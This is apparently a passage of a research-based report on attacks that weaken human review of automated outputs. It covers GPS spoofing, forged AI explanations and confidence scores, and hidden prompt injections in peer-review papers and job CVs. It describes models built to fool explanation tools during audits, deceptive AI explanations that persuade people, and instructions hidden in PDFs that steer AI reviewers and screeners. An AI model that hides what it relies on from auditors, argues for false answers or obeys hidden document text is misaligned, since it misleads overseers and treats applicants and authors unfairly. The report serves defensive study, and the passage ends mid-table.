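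Authentication helps ships only if their receivers check the codes and their bridge systems respond when a check fails. It also can't stop jamming. Checking the message alone doesn't prevent someone from recording genuine signals and retransmitting them with a delay, which can shift the calculated position even though every code is valid. A receiver with two antennas can help by measuring the direction of the signals, since those from real satellites arrive from across the sky, while those from a single transmitter all arrive from one direction. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this technique especially promising for ships, which have room for the equipment.

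Ships could also use stronger signals. BIMCO, a shipping association, says new products use communications satellites in low orbits, whose signals are harder to jam. But a signal's strength alone doesn't prove where it came from.

### When alarms become routine

In the Royal Institute of Navigation's survey, 27% of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect spoofing, compared with 20% for jamming and 36% for false AIS reports. These answers don't measure how well the systems perform, because someone who had followed a false position without discovering it would have had no reason to doubt the equipment.

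Researchers could measure performance directly in a simulator. Crews expecting an ordinary passage would see their GPS position drift slowly away from the true one, and the researchers would record how many took an independent fix (v) and how many of those corrected the course in time (d). The trial would need a control group with a working GPS to show how many crews raise a false alarm. Repeating it with crews who had just spent several days in GPS interference would show whether frequent alarms make them more or less alert.

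Repeated false alarms may make ships' officers and traffic operators less alert. People who monitor reliable automation tend to stop checking it, and people who silence alarms that turn out not to matter could similarly learn to ignore them. The *Marco Polo* officers acknowledged every alarm without dealing with the fault, and one of them had seen similar problems before. Marine Link reports that when the cargo ship *Trinity Bay* ran aground, a technical fault was giving an operator at the Great Barrier Reef traffic service an abnormally high number of false alerts. These cases are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove that it caused anyone to miss a warning.

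Interference also takes up the attention that mariners need for checking. In The Navigator's *WAYPOINT* (2026), which covers the same survey, about a third of 245 mariners reported a large effect on their workload and another 42% a moderate one. More than 60% of those who described their response had called for extra people, in some cases to help silence alarms. Extra people may improve safety for a few hours, but calling them can interrupt the rest of someone who has the next watch. One respondent had nobody to call because everyone in the crew already had a fixed watch.

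## Manipulated explanations and confidence scores

In many AI-aided decisions, a confidence score or an explanation is the reviewer's cue to check an output more closely. A reviewer who can't examine every case will look harder at an output scored 55% than at one scored 97%, and harder at a diagnosis whose stated reasons make no sense. If an attacker falsifies the score or the explanation, the reviewer loses that cue, even when the evidence needed to expose the error is intact.

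Suppose a reviewer examines 80% of outputs with low confidence scores and 10% of the rest, and 60% of the model's ordinary errors have low scores. The look rate (v) for ordinary errors is then 52% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). If every planted error has a high score, v for planted errors is 10%. With s = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the chance that an attack takes effect, s(1 − v·d), rises from 37% to 64%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. An organisation that measured v on ordinary errors would overestimate its protection against planted ones.

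### Explanations that hide what a model uses

A feature explanation lists the facts that most influenced an output, such as earlier arrests in a prediction of whether a defendant will flee. Complex models don't produce such a list, so separate software derives one from their behaviour. Developers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which its simple rules give the same answer as the model.

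An explanation can have perfect fidelity without naming anything the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every case:

model: predict "yes" if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: predict "yes" if x₁ ≥ 0

The two rules always agree, but users might welcome the use of x₁ and forbid the use of x₂. Real features seldom match this closely, but race often correlates with features such as zip code, so an explanation can omit race and still reproduce most of a model's predictions.

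To test the effect on users, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They showed 41 law students either its actual rules or one of three explanations, each with a fidelity of 97% to 99%. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. "Court history" in the table means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had considered relevant.

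| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and court history | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with court history but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. It appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students were deciding whether to adopt a model, so a similar deception in a real court system could affect every later defendant.

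In that experiment, the explanation was misleading but the model behaved normally. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, instead built models that cause explanation software to produce misleading results. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's influence by giving the model many altered versions of a case and recording how its output changes. Many of these artificial cases are unlike real ones, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years' work experience. A model can learn to recognise them and base its output on a harmless feature, while using race to make decisions about real people. The tool then reports the harmless feature as the basis for the model's decisions.

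*SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend both tools against this attack. An auditor could also compare the model's decisions for different groups of real people, which would reveal unequal treatment without relying on any explanation.

### Explanations tuned to how people react

An attacker can also design an explanation around the reviewer's habits. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and explanations. The participants predicted incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or looked for political bias or toxic language in text.

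Li and Yin used these records to train a small neural network, H, which predicts a person's decision from the case (x), the AI's recommendation (m) and the explanation (e). They then searched for a new explanation, e′, that would lead people to a chosen decision, t:

minimise L(H(x, m, e′), t) over e′, provided that e′ still supports m

L is a loss that is small when the predicted decision matches t. The method resembles the attacks on medical images, but it targets a model of the reviewer instead of the diagnostic model. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, and the system's recommendation stays the same. The attack worked even though H, the model of behaviour, predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% to 79% of the time.

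In the adversarial test, Li and Yin chose targets that favoured one group over another, such as "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white ones. They showed the resulting explanations to 310 people and ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations to others. For income and reoffending, the manipulated explanations widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as defendants whom participants wrongly expected to reoffend. For political bias, they widened the gap in false negatives. The effect on toxic language was weaker and could be due to chance. Li and Yin made two comparisons for each of the four tasks, and three of the eight were clearly significant.

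Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones. This suggests that they noticed nothing odd, but nobody had asked them to look for tampering, and they might have been better at spotting it with a warning.

With different targets, the same method made people more accurate in three of the four tasks. An organisation could therefore have a good reason to run such software, and an attacker who gained control of it would only have to change t. Li and Yin also stress the need to protect records of how people respond to AI advice, because an attacker needs them to build H.

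### Fluent text in defence of a wrong answer

Language models can defend a wrong answer in plain language. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true, then let them revise each rating after seeing an AI verdict. Some people saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Deceptive verdicts on headlines changed beliefs more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion.

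The explanations came from GPT-3, which is now obsolete, and newer models write more convincingly. The trivia items also need caution, because one example in the paper treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and so labels a correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive.

*When AI Persuades* studied this kind of manipulation with a newer model and proposed a measure of its success, the trust gap ΔT. For a question q and a persuasive style s,

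ΔT(q, s) = mean trust in a wrong answer to q, defended in style s − mean trust in the right answer to q, with a benign explanation

ΔT is positive when people trusted the wrong answer more than the right one, negative when they trusted it less, and zero when they trusted both equally.

In the experiment, 205 people each saw 40 questions, each with an AI answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and their explanations came in the same range of styles as those for the right answers. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had relied on. They named the explanation about 65% of the time. They named their own knowledge 20% of the time when the answer was wrong and 25% when it was right.

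| What participants said they relied on | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |

The first row is probably less alarming than it looks, because participants sorted themselves into these groups. Someone who knew enough to recognise a wrong answer would probably report relying on knowledge, leaving the first row to people who had little else to rely on. Across all trials, participants trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so as a group they could distinguish the two slightly.

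The 0.06-point difference in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.253), but that doesn't prove that trust was equal. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 points more trust in wrong answers to 0.16 points more trust in right ones. Any true difference in this group is therefore probably small, although the calculation treats all ratings as independent, even though each person gave 40.

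Answers were wrong in 75% of the trials, far more often than in any system people would keep using. This may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users, and average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. It may also have reduced their trust in right answers, which would bring the two averages closer together.

Participants also rated their trust but never had to accept or reject an answer, so the results can't be converted into a look rate (v) or a catch rate (d). No one saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added.

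People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). They trusted wrong answers less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98) and in social science and law (3.92 against 5.04). One possible reason is that readers can find the faulty step in a logical argument, whereas a false medical statistic has no steps to check. On easy questions in any subject, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones.

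The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery generally did worse than neutrality. Jones and colleagues, however, found that flattery was the tactic most associated with success when an AI assistant argued with students, so flattery may work better in a conversation than in a single paragraph. In their experiments, the assistant was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if the student was already very confident, so the falsity of a claim did little to protect unsure students.

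### Showing the case for and against an answer

If a one-sided explanation discourages checking, an explanation that includes objections might encourage it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged AI answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

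One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
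| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. One-sided arguments did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces increased acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw them judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. People who saw the two-sided version were the least likely to accept wrong answers, which is what matters most against planted errors.

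Even that advantage is uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements, which chance could easily produce. The paper gives no significance tests with these results.

Participants' sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but correctly judged whether an answer was right only 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time.

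The two-sided format would help against an attack only if the attacker did not control the text. An attacker who controlled it could add a weak objection that the reviewer would easily dismiss. A separate system could write the case against the answer, but it would have to draw on evidence the attacker had not altered.

### Calibration and false confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among 100 outputs with a score of 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points at that score.

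Calibration describes groups of cases, so it reveals little about a single falsified score. Suppose 200 outputs are scored at 95%, and 190 of them are correct. An attacker then raises the score of one wrong output from 55% to 95%. Now 190 of the 201 outputs in the group are correct, or 94.5%, which would not look suspicious in an audit. But if staff check only outputs scored below 70%, they will no longer check the altered one.

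Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describes altered inputs that badly distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels, and finds that existing defences have significant limitations. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) discusses the danger for systems that set uncertain cases aside. An overconfidence attack makes such a system less likely to set aside its wrong outputs, so an ordinary error can go unreviewed, and a user would not notice because the labels don't change.

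Attacks that change a model's answer can also leave its confidence high. In the dermoscopy study, the models stayed confident after a single word reversed their diagnoses. With language models, an attacker may get this misplaced confidence without extra effort. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research showing that language models are less accurate in English when they use expressions of certainty.

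A system can seem confident without displaying a score. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people take a statement without hedges as a confident one. The people who rate answers during a model's training also often prefer confident answers, correct or not, which may teach the model to sound sure.

### Whether reviewers notice inflated scores

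In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can detect false confidence. Their 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

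In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task. Beforehand, the researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

| | Calibrated AI, no help | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the overconfidence | n/a | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 28.2% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
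| Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | 73.0% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, in percentage points | 11.9 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Without help, most people believed the inflated scores were accurate, and they followed more wrong advice. They had little chance of noticing the exaggeration because they had no feedback and only ten practice photographs, over which a ten-point exaggeration amounts to one extra error.

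With help, people recognised that the AI's confidence scores were exaggerated and followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. The help did not reliably increase their overall gain from the AI. They came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, when they could have discounted only the scores. A general warning that scores may be false could therefore lead an organisation to miss many good decisions.

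A planted error would be harder to recognise than these inflated scores. The experimenters raised the AI's confidence across the whole task, whereas an attacker could raise it on one case and leave the rest accurate, so feedback on the other cases would make the scores look trustworthy. However, mistaking Chicago for New York has no serious consequences, and a professional might check a confident output more carefully when a patient's treatment depended on it.

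The effect of an AI's confidence can also be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their confidence did not depend on what kind of explanation they saw or whether they saw one.

People sometimes resist a confident system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. The more confident the AI was in accusing someone of lying, the more their judgements generally differed from its verdict. This could be partly because a more extreme verdict leaves more room to differ. But people also differed much more from accusations than from verdicts of truthfulness, perhaps because they hesitate to call someone a liar. An attacker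 might therefore gain little by attaching a high confidence score to a false accusation.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from people doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays and 48 Siemens factory workers to look for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. All participants saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group in each profession also saw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the score.

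| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Followed correct AI outputs | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled wrong AI outputs | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty images that people identify and the share of normal images that they clear. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps helped only by reducing false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy images with heatmaps and about 68% without.

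Those radiologists also overruled fewer of the AI's errors. If radiologists responded to planted errors the same way, heatmaps would improve everyday performance while making an attack slightly more likely to succeed. The evidence is weak because the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The AI was also wrong on only five of the circuit boards, but there the heatmaps helped workers catch its errors.

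The difference may come from how easily people can judge the highlighted spot. A worker can usually see whether a component is missing, while a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous even after close study. An explanation makes checking easier when it points the reviewer to evidence that can settle the question. It also has to reflect what the model did, as these heatmaps presumably did.

An accurate explanation could expose some attacks, but clinicians may not act on it. Ghosh and colleagues designed their altered medical images to draw a model's attention to the background, and a heatmap of that attention might look wrong to a radiologist. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which deliberately biased diagnostic models sharply reduced clinicians' accuracy. Explanations did not restore it, even when they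 plainly showed a model relying on something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's thin bones. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians in the study saw explanations and 231 did not.

Other medical studies have found limited benefits from explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. The paper cites an earlier study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. However, some participants in the prescribing study said the factors the AI listed seemed physiologically implausible, so they were reading the explanations critically.

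For written explanations, *When AI Persuades* suggests that software look up every citation and figure and mark those it cannot verify. This would address the style that participants found most persuasive, but the paper does not test it. An attacker could still cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, and a reviewer would have to open the source to find the error. Whether reviewers do this depends largely on how their organisation arranges the work.

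## Hidden instructions in papers and job applications

People often use an AI summary or score to avoid reading a whole document. The document's author can exploit this by putting instructions in the file that reach the model but are invisible on the page. The visible text stays the same, so a reviewer who read it would still have sound evidence for judging the paper or application. Like invisible changes to a medical image, this attack depends mainly on a low look rate (v).

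### Why models confuse content with instructions

A language model receives its task and its material as one sequence of text. An employer's software might combine a request to score an applicant with the full text of a CV. A command inside the CV looks much like the commands the model has learned to follow. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's request over anything in the document, but this learned tendency can fail in a particular case.

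*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) defines the weakness as untrusted text reaching the part of the input that the model treats as instructions. Software that joins the request and the document without marking the boundary between them always has this weakness. Marking the boundary may help, but *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) concludes from earlier research that no general defence fully prevents prompt injection.

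A document file stores its characters separately from the directions for drawing them. A person sees only the drawn page, but software often extracts the characters directly, so hidden text can reach the model. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) found that tools that extracted characters from the file passed hidden text to the model, while a tool that read an image of the page did not. ChatGPT's website picked up the hidden text and Gemini's did not, so the same file could be an attack on one service and harmless on another.

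### The preprints of July 2025

In July 2025, news media reported that researchers had posted preprints online with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. At least 17 papers contained such instructions, according to the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025). Their authors had uploaded the source files, where anyone could read the hidden text. The true number is probably higher, since authors who uploaded only a finished PDF would have been harder to catch. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors were sharing them.

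Conferences generally forbade reviewers to delegate their work to AI, and some authors cited this rule to defend their hidden instructions. One of them, who believed that an AI-written review had already led to the rejection of one of their papers, compared the hidden text to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a thief, saying "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules." But unlike hot sauce, a favourable review does the rule-breaker no harm. It benefits the author, and if the conference has limited room, other authors lose out. An instruction that made the AI refuse to write a review would avoid this problem, as the author accepted in hindsight, though they pointed out that a reviewer who noticed the instruction could easily get around it.

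The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the defence. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it compared the practice to bribing a reviewer, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take the bribe. ICML did permit hidden instructions meant only to detect AI use. Another conference had already rejected, without review, a paper by the author who made the hot-sauce argument. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions over one hidden instruction, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

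### How far hidden text moves an AI review

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed separate versions of the papers with no added text, with a short instruction to review favourably, and with an instruction to review unfavourably. The table shows how often four of the models gave a score that amounted to acceptance.

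| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers had given such scores 43% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated nearly every paper favorably anyway, so an author had little to gain from manipulating it. The rise for GPT-5-mini is better evidence that the attack could help a paper. DeepSeek-R1's stability probably doesn't indicate good security, because 70% of its ratings were numbers the review form didn't allow. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make models easier to manipulate.

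Theocharopoulos and colleagues tested English, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic versions of an instruction to reject the paper. Llama 3, an openly available model, reviewed 484 papers that ICML had accepted, seeing only the first 6,000 characters of each. The average score out of ten fell by 6.2 points with the English instruction, 5.2 with the Japanese and 4.2 with the Chinese. The Arabic version had almost no effect, perhaps because the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. With the English version, 52.5% of all 484 papers went from acceptance to strong rejection.

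No author would want that result for their own paper. The experiment shows how much hidden text can control a model, but it doesn't show how much an author could gain, because good papers have more room to fall than to rise.

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues found much weaker effects in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* They put hidden praise on every page of 400 papers and had three older models review them. Average scores rose by about 0.3 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.4 to 0.5 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and did not reliably change with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini detected the hidden text in one paper and gave it a score of 1. When the person requesting the review also told the model to recommend rejection, the hidden praise softened only GPT-4o mini's scores.

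The input format may explain part of the difference. Keuper supplied extracted text, while Bonifazi and colleagues supplied PDF files. A service that reads PDFs as page images might never receive the hidden words. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did respond to them, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the instructions also differed between the studies, and wording can matter a great deal.

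Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that the wording of the hidden instruction had the largest effect of the factors they varied, while repeating the instruction made no consistent difference. Their main experiment covered 12 models, including several released in 2026, and 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They measured how many of the papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10 reached 8 or more once the file contained a hidden instruction.

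| Model | ICLR 2025 papers first scored below 8 | Of these, raised to 8 or more | Same measure, NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.4% | 25.0% | 68.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both came out in 2026, so newer models are not automatically safer. They also score papers very differently. Without any attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least an 8, so the hidden text raised only about 9% of all the papers from below 8 to 8 or higher. GPT-5.4 hardly ever gave an 8, so an attack had to raise its scores further to count as a success. It still seems resistant, because its score rose at all for only 7% to 13% of the low-scoring papers, and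 some of those increases may be ordinary variation.

Authors may not even need hidden text. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that changes of presentation alone can game an AI review.

 
Such changes are visible to anyone who opens the paper, so a search for hidden text would not find them.

None of these experiments included a person who could overrule the AI. They measure s, the chance that the manipulation fools the model, but not v or the catch rate (d).

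### How ICML 2026 caught reviewers with hidden text

Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI during peer review, often against the rules. ICML set two policies for its 2026 conference. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

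The organisers then tested whether reviewers kept to the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. It told any AI model that read the file to include two phrases in its review. For each paper, the organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs.

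Both phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. This was about 1% of all reviews. That total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, so the rate among people under the ban must have been higher. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews contained the phrases.

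The rejected papers were the reviewers' own. ICML requires at least one author of each submission to review other people's work, as Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026) explains. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing to meet this requirement, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not meeting it for an active submission. The post by Agarwal and colleagues originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, an error the organisers corrected on 26 March.

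The case is rare evidence from real work that text hidden in a document can pass through a model and a person into an official record. Some of the 506 reviewers may have read what they submitted and seen nothing odd in the phrases, since the ones NeurIPS later used for a similar check included "The claims of the paper". The case also doesn't show what share of AI users were careless, because nobody knows how many used AI and then rewrote the text.

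An author could use the same method to request praise, but the results would be less certain. In tests before the deadline, most leading models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. A model may comply with a request for two harmless phrases but resist a request for a high score. A person can also notice an undeserved high score more easily, especially if other reviewers have read the same paper and disagree.

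### False accusations and objections

The organisers flagged reviews that contained both phrases from the hidden instruction, which would almost never happen by chance, rather than using general AI-text detectors, which try to recognise a machine's style. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban, across the whole conference, at one in 10,000. That figure covers only chance matches. A reviewer who quoted the hidden instruction in a complaint would also have used both phrases, so a person checked every flagged review.

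The method misses far more than it falsely flags. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for most of the review period, and anyone who knew about them could remove them or edit the resulting phrases out of their reviews. The organisers expected to catch mainly people who had pasted the AI's text straight into the form. They claimed only that the reviewer had used AI at some point, and made no claim about the quality of the reviews.

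Scientists objected more loudly when NeurIPS adopted the idea later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer had found the hidden text when he converted a paper to another format, and he rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had put the text there. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same text in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She thinks such traps may filter out some bad reviews but leave peer review's larger problems unsolved.

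Auer's mistake raises the more practical objection. The probability of 0.0001 applies only to reviewers, not to authors whom a reviewer might blame for the organisers' text. NeurIPS has told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asked. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says the method is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

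### How common hidden text is in CVs

Applicants use the same technique on employers. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse found a trick in about 1% of CVs in the first half of 2025. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI. In a Greenhouse survey described by Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text or instructions.

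These figures may count different things. Someone who has tried hidden text once would answer yes in a survey, even if most of their applications contained none. Hidden text can also be accidental, such as fragments left by file-conversion software.

The best measurement comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used software to check 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden instructions. The software flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In the dataset with the longer history, the share flagged was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

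More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, job requirements or work experience, intended to match an employer's keywords, and no hidden instructions. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before AI screening of this kind was common. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown implies that about 140 of the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden commands. Hidden keywords work differently from commands, because the model only has to treat them as accurate, not as instructions to follow.

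### What added text does to a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one CV, either praising the applicant or telling the model to rank that person first. Neither sentence added a qualification. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, and in others half had ten years' experience. The table gives the average number of places the applicant with the altered CV gained.

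| Applicant with the added text | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, in an equal pool | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality make the attack less effective on average. Their figures support this for praise, but with both models, a less experienced applicant who used a command gained more in a mixed pool than in an equal one. If DeepSeek had otherwise ranked the five more experienced applicants first, a less experienced applicant would have started in about eighth place, and a gain of 6.5 places would usually put that person first or second.

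The advantage shrinks as more applicants add hidden text, and with DeepSeek it nearly disappears once about 80% of the pool has done so. Real applicant pools are far below that share. If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, an applicant who uses it in a pool of ten would have no rival doing the same about 91% of the time.

Evidence from actual hiring is mostly anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden instructions. She may have applied for different jobs or at a better time, and people are more likely to report successes than failures. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that such tricks influence neither the software nor the people using it. Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions, so their study can't settle whether the tricks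 work in actual hiring.

### The applicants nobody reads

Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), a guide for job seekers, calls human review "the final gate". Human review protects employers better than it protects other applicants. A recruiter who reads the CV or interviews the applicant can see that the AI's praise was unjustified, which keeps the employer from hiring someone unsuitable.

Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter reads the 20 CVs that the software ranks highest. Hidden text in one CV moves it from 60th place to fifth. The recruiter reads that CV and rejects it, so the check appears to have worked. But the applicant who would have been 20th is now 21st, and nobody reads their application. To undo the harm, the recruiter would have to read one more CV, which requires recognising that the ranking was wrong, not just that one applicant was weak.

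There appear to be no published figures on how often recruiters read applications that software has ranked low. One applicant told The Star that he used hidden text because he believed no person would otherwise see his CV. For everyone outside the shortlist, v may be close to zero, as with payments below a bank's threshold.

### Comparing the file with the visible page

Hidden text can be detected in a way that forged medical images can't, because the file contains both the text a machine reads and the page a person sees. Software can compare the two and flag any text a person could not see. This works on hidden keywords as well as commands, since it doesn't depend on what the words mean.

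Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors. One uses simple rules to find text that is hard to see, then asks a language model whether it looks like deliberate manipulation. The other gives a vision-language model both the page images and the extracted text and asks how they differ. They ran both detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
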